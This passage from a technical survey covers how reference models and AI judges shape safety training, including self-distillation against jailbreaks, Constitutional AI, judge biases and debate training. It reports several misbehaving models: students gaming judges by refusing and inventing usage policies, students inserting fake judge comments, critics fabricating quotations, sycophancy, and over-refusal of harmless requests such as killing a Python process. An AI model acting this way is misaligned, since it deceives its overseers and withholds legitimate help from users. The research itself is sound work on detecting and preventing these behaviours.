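*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) repeats the procedure in rounds. Each round starts by attacking the current model with several automated methods and freezing a copy of it. The model being trained, the student, answers the request with the attack applied, while the copy sees only the plain request. If a judge model rates the student's answer harmful, training moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's at each token of that answer. Unlike training on complete refusals, this gives the student practice in backing out of an answer that has begun to comply.

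They compared the result with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), an earlier defense that trains on fixed refusals. The first column of figures shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which at least one of the main attacks succeeded, and the second shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests answered |
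|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-distillation, 5 rounds | 14 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-distillation, 7 rounds | 8 | 44.0 |

The Qwen student was much harder to jailbreak. When the researchers wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for it, it still switched to refusing more often than the DAT model did. But its refusal rate on harmless prompts with double meanings rose from 8% to 68%. In one answer, it called terminating a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands for doing it.

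The training guarded against this with a second loss term that kept the student close to the frozen copy on ordinary prompts. In a one-round test on Llama, the student answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts with this term and none without it. However, each round's student becomes the next round's frozen copy, so the term limits drift within each round but not the total drift from the original model. Losing 18% of the remaining harmless answers per round would take the answer rate from 84% to 31% in five rounds, although the actual decline was uneven. A natural fix to test would be keeping the student close to the original model on harmless prompts in every round.

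### When the plain answer is wrong

Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a bound that shows closer matching helps only if the copy is already safe. At any point partway through an answer, the two models' chances of ending in a refusal differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the student's possible continuations under attack and the copy's continuations with the plain request. If K is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. A student whose copy refuses from that point 95% of the time will then refuse at least 85% of the time, while one whose copy refuses 10% of the time will refuse at most 20% of the time.

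The same is true of consistency training in general. If a model is unsafe on 5% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones, perfect consistency only lowers the second figure to 5%. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could train a model to be consistently unsafe, so they kept only requests that the model refused in their plain form. Akhondzadeh and colleagues dropped requests that the copy complied with, and they told the Llama copy that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. In both projects, people or a classifier decided the right answer before the earlier version supplied the wording.

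These filters catch unsafe answers to harmful requests, but they wouldn't catch a mistaken refusal. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill Python processes, then explains it when the user mentions being a system administrator. If that pair got into the training data, the model would learn to ignore the user's job and refuse both times. Something similar could happen with facts. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy data, the user always suggests a wrong answer, so a student can do well in training by always ignoring the user's opinion, and may then ignore it even when the user is right and the model's first answer was wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. Someone has to decide which parts of a prompt should make no difference, because that can't be determined from a model's answer to the shorter prompt.

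### How the goblins spread

An earlier version can also become a target without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces such a case through several generations of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

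The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt included instructions to use playful language and show enthusiasm for knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

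The investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures. The written prompt called for playfulness, but nobody had asked for creatures. Like many scores that stand in for human judgment, the reward had a bias its designers hadn't noticed.

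OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the personality training, and describes a loop that could have strengthened it. Playful answers that happen to contain the tic are rewarded, the model produces more of them, and some become fine-tuning data, which makes the model use the tic even more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

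The anchoring formula shows roughly how fast such a loop can compound. Suppose a reward favors a phrase by 1, β is 1, and the phrase starts in 0.1% of answers. With a fixed reference, its share can't rise above 0.27%. If each updated model becomes the reference for the next round, its share rises to 0.27%, then 0.73%, then 2.0%. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI doesn't say which anchors it used or how much the reused outputs contributed.

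Removing the source of a habit doesn't remove it from models and data that have already picked it up. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

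### The return to an earlier GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI used an earlier version of GPT-4o as the standard by restoring it. An update rolled out on April 24 and 25 had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior."

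OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

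Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written policy, the Model Spec, already had a section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. But that section couldn't stop the launch without a test that measured sycophancy. OpenAI could restore the previous version within a day, and millions of people had already experienced its behavior.

Restoring the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 removed what the update had added but left the older faults in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the most recent GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, a score of 0.052 (lower is better). The card doesn't give a score for the withdrawn update, and the GPT-4o it tested may not have been exactly the version restored in April. A developer who had used that GPT-4o as the standard for balanced behavior would have had no reason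 to aim for a lower score. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy directly and used the score as a reward. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

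## When the reference model acts as judge

Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people can read, so developers who want to reward balanced answers that don't flatter the user often use a judge model to score them. The judge's preferences then become the specification, even when the developer has also written a policy for it to apply.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). To train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm, they wrote 16 short principles and had models apply them.

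The first stage produces training answers. A model trained only to be helpful responds to a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. It then critiques its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The critique calls this an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. The researchers collected four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

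In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model was given the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The probability it assigned to each answer, such as 0.7 for the first, became that answer's label. The researchers trained a preference model, which scores individual answers, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning, using the preference model's scores as the reward.

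Crowd workers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. The new models also explained their objections instead of giving stock refusals. The comparison somewhat favored the new models, because the researchers told these workers to prefer explanations to evasion. The workers who had labeled the older models' training data didn't get that instruction and probably rewarded evasion.

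### Who interprets the principles?

Bai and colleagues saw the short list of principles as a gain in transparency. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and they point out that nobody can grasp the combined effect of so many. Anyone can read 16 principles, but the preference model learned from 182,831 machine-made comparisons, whose combined effect is just as hard to grasp. The researchers describe this stage as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles." Even with explicit principles, what "ethical" or "friendly" means in a particular conversation depends on the judge model's interpretation.

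When the researchers trained too long, some models became overly harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most of the hostile prompts. The preference model had apparently learned to reward reassurance, much as OpenAI's reward for playfulness came to favor mentions of goblins. Developers can easily amend written principles, but they have to notice the problem first. Here, rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

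*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model applying principles to a court deciding a case. Statutes and earlier decisions often leave more than one outcome open, so the court has to choose by weighing values such as justice and good policy. The court also gives reasons, which later courts can follow or dispute. The basic version of Constitutional AI produces only a probability for each answer, without reasons that anyone could follow or dispute.

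Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason before choosing. The judge was then nearly certain of its choices, even in close cases, and students trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The developers therefore partly determined how strong the judge's preferences were, which the principles don't specify.

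### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI trains the student on labels and revised answers but not on the principles behind them, so the student has to infer the rules, as the customer-management students of Slutzky and colleagues did. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the student the text of the policy. OpenAI developed it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

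OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but given no safety data. It puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them on its own. The same judge then supplies the reward in reinforcement learning.

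In one example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments for a porn site without the police being able to trace them. The model decodes it, considers the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Readers of the reasoning can see which rule it cites and object if the rule doesn't fit.

OpenAI reports that o1 balanced resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the method, because o1 was also a new kind of model that reasoned at length. The method also still depends on a judge, even with the policy text. If the judge misreads a clause, the error affects both which examples it lets through and which answers it rewards. The student could then learn to cite the policy in support of the misreading.

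In its later tests of compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI still gives the grading model a short note on what counts as compliance for each prompt. In one test, the user asks for three romantic options for a poem, but only a single haiku is acceptable under the note. OpenAI says that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that the notes make grading more accurate. Comparing grades with and without the notes also shows where a model already interprets the policy as intended. A developer could run the same comparison on a judge before using it for training.

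### Why a judge's errors are different

A student that faithfully copies a teacher makes the teacher's mistakes about as often as the teacher does. If the teacher leaves out an important warning in 1% of its answers, the student leaves it out in about 1% too. But a judge may give high scores to answers containing a mistake it never makes in its own answers. Training on those scores then makes such answers more common, and can continue until the student gives them nearly every time.

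Even a small bias in the judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is right and mentions a rare exception. Answer B leaves out the exception and sounds more certain. A careful reader gives A 8.0 out of 10 and B 7.7. The judge scores the content the same way but adds 0.5 for a confident tone, so B gets 8.2 and ranks above A.

If the student originally gives B 20% of the time and training includes an anchor to the original model with a strength of 0.1, the ideal student gives B about 65% of the time under the judge's scores and about 1% under the careful reader's. The judge's bias is only half a point, so the judge would still correctly rank any two answers that the reader scored more than half a point apart, and a test of clearly good and clearly bad answers would miss the bias. Training would expose it because training compares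 many similar answers to the same prompt and favors whichever features raise the score. The student may also learn to sound confident on other subjects, including ones it knows little about.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's accuracy predicts what happens in training. They treated one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, used the small judges' scores as the reward for training other models, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9.

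The judge with the higher agreement did worse in training. Students trained with judges that scored directly got rising scores from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Students trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that these students had learned to trick the judge by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate.

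The trick also worked on other judges. In a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a Llama-3.1-8B student trained this way beat the baseline model's answers 89.6% of the time, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 beat them 85.2% of the time. The judges' prompt already included a rule to guard against answers written to get high scores. The researchers left out the anchoring penalty after finding that it didn't improve performance.

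This result is especially worrying for a developer making a safety update, because the trick looks like careful behavior and a judge asked to reward safety might be even more likely to accept it. Adding a stronger judge to check the first one wouldn't necessarily help, because gpt-oss-120b was the stronger judge here.

### Length, order and family

Developers can measure some biases before training starts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three that earlier work had found when judges compare two answers: favoring an answer for its position, its length, or its origin in the judge's own model family. It measures each bias as the gap between the judge's confidence and how often people agree. If a judge is 80% sure of the longer answer in a group of comparisons, and people prefer that answer in only 65% of them, the bias is 15 percentage points. The gap is measured separately for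 high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts, since errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out.

The paper then corrects the judge's confidence using a set of human-labeled comparisons. This reduced the known biases on five datasets and made the judge more accurate. The guarantee is stronger for biases that the developer names in advance. But the correction is based on the answers in the labeled set, and a student in training may move toward quite different answers.

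A simpler way to cancel a fixed preference for the first answer is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This doesn't correct biases related to length or model family. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges can also contradict themselves when the format changes. A judge may prefer the first of two answers when it compares them, yet give the second a higher score when it sees each alone. A developer who tests a judge on pairs and then trains with its individual scores hasn't tested the scores used as the reward.

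Using a bigger judge isn't a reliable solution. On one set of human-labeled comparisons, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people 64.8% of the time, while Qwen3-8B agreed 70.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to ignore order, length and formatting and to give consistent verdicts across formats. It reached 76.8%, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

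Family bias is a particular problem because developers often use related models to write training data and to judge the results. The judge may then score a student higher for learning the judge's habits, which is known as preference leakage. Liu, Yu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as their standard partly to avoid this, since they had built the smaller judges from Qwen3 models. If a judge with family bias scored a student that started as its copy, it could reward the student for not changing and penalize improvements.

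### The same rubric with different judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the judge matters when the written standard stays the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges, all using the same rubrics, which list what a good answer to each question should contain. The table shows, as percentages, the trained models' scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and the share of their responses that reached a 4,000-character limit in a shorter version of the test.

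| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Responses at the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 42.9 |

The gap between the best and worst judge was 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.9 points that training with the worst judge added. The student trained with DeepSeek was better at referring emergencies and asking for missing context, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini was better at expressing uncertainty. The rubrics didn't determine these differences, so the judges must have applied the rubrics differently.

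The student trained with gpt-oss-120b reached the length limit in nearly all its responses and scored 20.8% on the shorter version of the test, below the original model's 26.6%. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini reward cut the share of responses at the limit from 42.9% to 0.2% without lowering the score. This fix was easy because length is easy to count, but a bias toward agreeing with the user, for example, has no such simple measure.

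### Combining judges

Averaging scores from several judges reduces their individual biases but not the biases they share, as with labels from several weak supervisors. Suppose four judges each overrate long answers by 0.5 points and also make independent errors, typically of 0.4 points. Averaging their scores cuts the typical independent error to 0.2 points, but long answers still get an extra 0.5.

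*Judging the Judges* reports that averaging Gemini and DeepSeek gave a score of 30.7%, between their separate results. Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed raised the score to 34.7%. The best combination used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident, and also excluded disputed answers. It scored 36.4%, compared with 33.9% for the best single judge.

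GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader for these results, which might have favored some students. But when the researchers had a model from another family regrade the responses, the ranking was similar and the combined method still came first. The gain may still be less secure than it looks. In the shorter test, excluding 5% of answers raised the score from 31.4% to 33.0%, but excluding 2% lowered it to 27.3%, so the result depends heavily on the cutoff. On a science test repeated over five training runs, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

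Excluding disputed answers also weakens safety training. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the eight answers to the same prompt, and makes above-average answers more likely. An excluded answer gets the average reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Suppose seven of the eight answers get 4 out of 5 from both judges, and the eighth gets 5 from one judge and 1 from the other because only the second judge detected a dangerous dose. Averaging the two scores would give the eighth answer a 3, and training would make it less likely. If the answer is excluded, the student doesn't learn from the correct low score.

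Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. They recommend separate checks for such biases. For a safety update, it might be better to send disputed answers to people, or to let any judge's safety objection lower the reward. The second option would probably increase refusals, since the most cautious judge could lower the reward even if the others disagreed.

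### Turning a constitution into a rubric

Another approach is to make the judge's preferences visible enough to edit. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to break down Claude's constitution into 329 separate items, such as overstating certainty, facilitating harm or giving excessively harsh feedback. A judge scores each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

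reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₙ × scoreₙ

To estimate starting weights, the researchers had a model rank sample answers using the constitution as guidance, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings. They used the 89 items that mattered in their experiments. In the example of the two medicines, the bonus for a confident tone might show up as a positive weight on overstating certainty, which the developer could make negative.

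Some faults can't be identified from a single answer. For example, a model that agrees with a user could be flattering them or giving an honest opinion. To grade sycophancy, the grader therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the substance changes.

Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the weights work as controls by changing some of them, picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuning three models on those answers. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved the models' answers to the right, including on topics left out of training, and had little effect on harmfulness. The starting weights rewarded sycophancy, and penalizing it made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions. In another experiment, the researchers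 trained reward models on gender-biased preference labels. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric-based ones reproduced much less of it.

The weights can't remove every conflict. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and someone still has to choose the balance. Models also still do the interpreting. One model wrote the items, and the model being trained scored them and produced the rankings behind the weights. A developer can see that "facilitating harm" has a large weight without knowing what the judge counts as facilitating harm.

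The training also optimized less heavily against the judge's scores than reinforcement learning does. It selected from existing answers, so the student could not learn over many rounds what raises each score. Gaebler and colleagues note that other rubric-based rewards are known to be exploitable when a model optimizes against them.

### Training a critic alongside the student

In debate training, a second model looks for flaws in the student's answer, and the judge sees both the answer and the criticism. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a judge weaker than the student. They think it is natural for AI developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, so weak judges could become common.

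The experiment used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, but kept those checks out of the main training. The student and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in two roles, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The student wrote a solution, the critic argued against it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the student, the student received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

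Without a critic, the student soon learned to manipulate the judge by inserting fake judge comments into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the student's accuracy didn't collapse after peaking at 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer-checking program supplied the reward, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

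The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which can leave too little room to explain a subtle error. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

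The reward affected behavior more than the written instructions did. One critic was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only real flaws. But it was rewarded only when the student lost, and it ended up nitpicking as much as a critic told to argue the strongest case against every solution. The reward also overrode an instruction to do badly. A student told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead, because correct solutions won more votes.

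It is unclear whether any of this would work for borderline requests, where no program can check the answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder for a judge to detect on such subjects. An explicit policy might help, because a critic could quote the clause that an answer breaks, but the judge would have to look it up. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations from the student's solution and easily swayed the judge. Adding a round for the student to reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate again.

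## Assessing a reference model and repairing what it passed on

When no program can check an answer, people have to decide what the right response is, and they should do so before comparing any models. Otherwise the reference model's answer tends to become the standard by default.

A developer can then state the intended behavior for the cases that matter, test the reference on them, train a control student from a different reference, and compare both students and the reference with the intended behavior on the same prompts. It also helps to test the student before the update, since it may already have some of the faults.

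### Stating the intended behavior and testing the reference

For the first step, a developer could copy the format of SpecBench, a test that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, built from 103 written rules and 1,500 prompts. The prompts cover five uses of a model, such as telling stories to children and explaining health topics. Two thirds of them invite unsafe answers, and the researchers disguised these as a malicious user might. A judge model marks each answer against every rule for that use as yes, no or not applicable. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other answer scores

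0.3 + 0.7 × (share of the applicable non-safety rules it follows).

An answer that breaks no safety rule and follows six of eight other rules gets 0.825. A refusal that breaks no safety rule gets at least 0.3, even if the request was harmless, so a developer worried about over-refusal should report scores on harmless prompts separately. The marks for individual rules are more useful here than the total because they show which rules the reference model breaks.

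The rules also need checking, because if two clauses conflict on a prompt, nobody can mark the reference right or wrong until someone settles the conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that searches a specification for contradictions.

When testing the reference, the developer should sample several answers to each prompt, because some errors don't appear when the model always chooses the most likely token. *ErrOPD* (2026) fine-tuned teachers to score eight items, using lists of which about a fifth stopped after the seventh. The teachers then stopped early in 19% to 22% of sampled outputs, but their outputs were still valid when they always chose the most likely token. Before distillation, the students had made this error in at most one of 808 samples, so a clear increase afterward would point to the teacher. A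 developer could plant a harmless error in a copy of the reference to see how readily a training method passes errors on.

### Why agreement is not a safety score

Suppose a developer runs a reference model and its student on 1,000 prompts, each of which should be either answered or refused, and people grade every response.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 940 | 20 | 960 |
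| Reference wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The models respond the same way on the 940 prompts they both get right and the 30 they both get wrong, so they agree on 97%. A perfect student would agree with the reference on only 96%, because it would differ on all 40 of the reference's errors. Ranking students by agreement would therefore put the perfect student below this one, which gets 50 prompts wrong. An exact copy of the reference would have 100% agreement and get 40 prompts wrong.

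The table also gives a first indication of inheritance. The reference errs on 4% of prompts and the student on 5%, so if their errors were independent, they would share about 0.04 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2. They share 30. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of shared errors into the part expected by chance and the excess:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

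Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ, the correlation between their errors, is about 0.66 in this example.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the student learned its errors from the reference. Suppose all the errors fall on 67 hard prompts, of which the reference gets 40 wrong and the student gets 50 wrong. Even if the errors are independent within that group, both models will fail on about 67 × (40/67) × (50/67) ≈ 30 of the same prompts.

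Models can also share a convention without one teaching it to the other. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions, from a graduate-level science set of 198, to which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers counted four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. In another, all four set up a problem about an accelerating object the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

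### What a control student adds

The control student should start from the same model as the first student and use the same prompts and training settings, with only the reference changed. The developer then checks the control on the 40 prompts the original reference got wrong, 30 of which the first student also got wrong. If the control gets 28 of the 40 wrong, the prompts are probably hard or the two references share the fault. If it gets only 8 wrong, about 22 of the first student's 30 errors probably came from its reference.

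The estimate is fairer if the two students have similar overall error rates, since a better control would share fewer errors with any model. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much two students of the same reference differ by chance. The control also helps explain the errors on the 20 prompts that only the first student got wrong. If the control fails on them too, the likelier cause is the starting model or the training method.

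*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) makes such a comparison for models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Yet distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. The harm was concentrated on jets where the student trained alone did better than the teacher, and where distillation pulled the student toward the teacher's mistakes. A developer who counted only inherited mistakes would have rejected a useful teacher, while the total alone would not have shown where distillation did harm.

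Comparing students of different teachers isolates the effects particular to the reference model, whereas a control without a teacher shows the effect of distillation as a whole. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained students on reasoning from three different teachers. Students of one teacher, AM-Thinking-32B, became markedly worse at recovering from a misleading line of reasoning, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of the other students. AM-Thinking-32B was also worse at this than the other teachers. The training data contained no errors, so checking the answers for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

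### How rare a fault can a test rule out?

If a student never fails in 3,000 independent trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.1%. A student with failure rate p would pass every trial with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. At that rate, a service handling a million similar requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the student fails once in 3,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%.

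These limits apply only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers, who search for prompts that fail. If 5% of the 3,000 prompts are in one language, that language has only 150 trials, and its limit is about 2%. Rewording each of 30 prompts 100 times doesn't give 3,000 independent trials, because a model that handles one wording will probably handle most of the others.

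The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

### Evaluators that share the reference's faults

People can't grade every response in a test this large, so developers often use a judge model. In the table above, a judge that makes exactly the reference's mistakes would approve the 30 shared faults and mark the 10 corrections as errors. It would report an error rate of 3% for the student and zero for the reference, because its safety score would be the same as the agreement score.

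Real judges overlap less than that, but still substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had no known connection. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match those of a strong reference.

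In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models without access to the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

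Students can acquire this advantage from their training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one student on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini 1.5's, then had judges compare the two. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student 60% and the other gives the same student 40%, the first judge's rate is 10 points above the average of 50%, so the score is 20%.

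| Relation between judge and the model that wrote the data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect wasn't universal, as the score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 were the two judges. The judges were also no better than chance at recognizing their students' writing, so asking a judge to identify the author wouldn't reveal the bias. A small classifier trained for this task identified the right student 82.4% of the time.

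Using a judge from another model family may not solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues tested classifiers that read models' internal activations and decide whether fixed claims are true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two classifiers in a pair still both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Under the formula, each model's own error rate contributes to shared errors even when the correlation is low, so an unrelated but inaccurate evaluator can miss just as much.

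The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on subjective ones. Judging a borderline request is closer to answering a subjective question, so there is still good reason to prefer an unrelated judge if it is accurate. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried only about as much information as two independent judges.

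Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask each model separately about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger." If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. In the paper's illustration, two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check detects those 6 but misses the other 4, because it can't distinguish models that accept only the false claim from models that accept only the true one.

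*SpecEval* (2025) checks whether a developer's specification, its model's answers and its own judge are consistent with one another. This can expose contradictions, but a model and judge that misread a clause in the same way would pass.

People therefore need to mark some of the answers on which the models agree. In the earlier table, reviewing only disagreements would find none of the 30 shared faults. A random sample of 100 from the 970 agreements would have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

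### Monitoring a student against its reference

The requests a student receives change after release, so the developer may want to keep checking whether it is worse than its reference. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a differential monitor for simpler probabilistic models, where "alignment" means how accurately a model predicts a system's next state. At each step, the tested model and a reference model each give probabilities for the next state, and the monitor scores both once the outcome is known.

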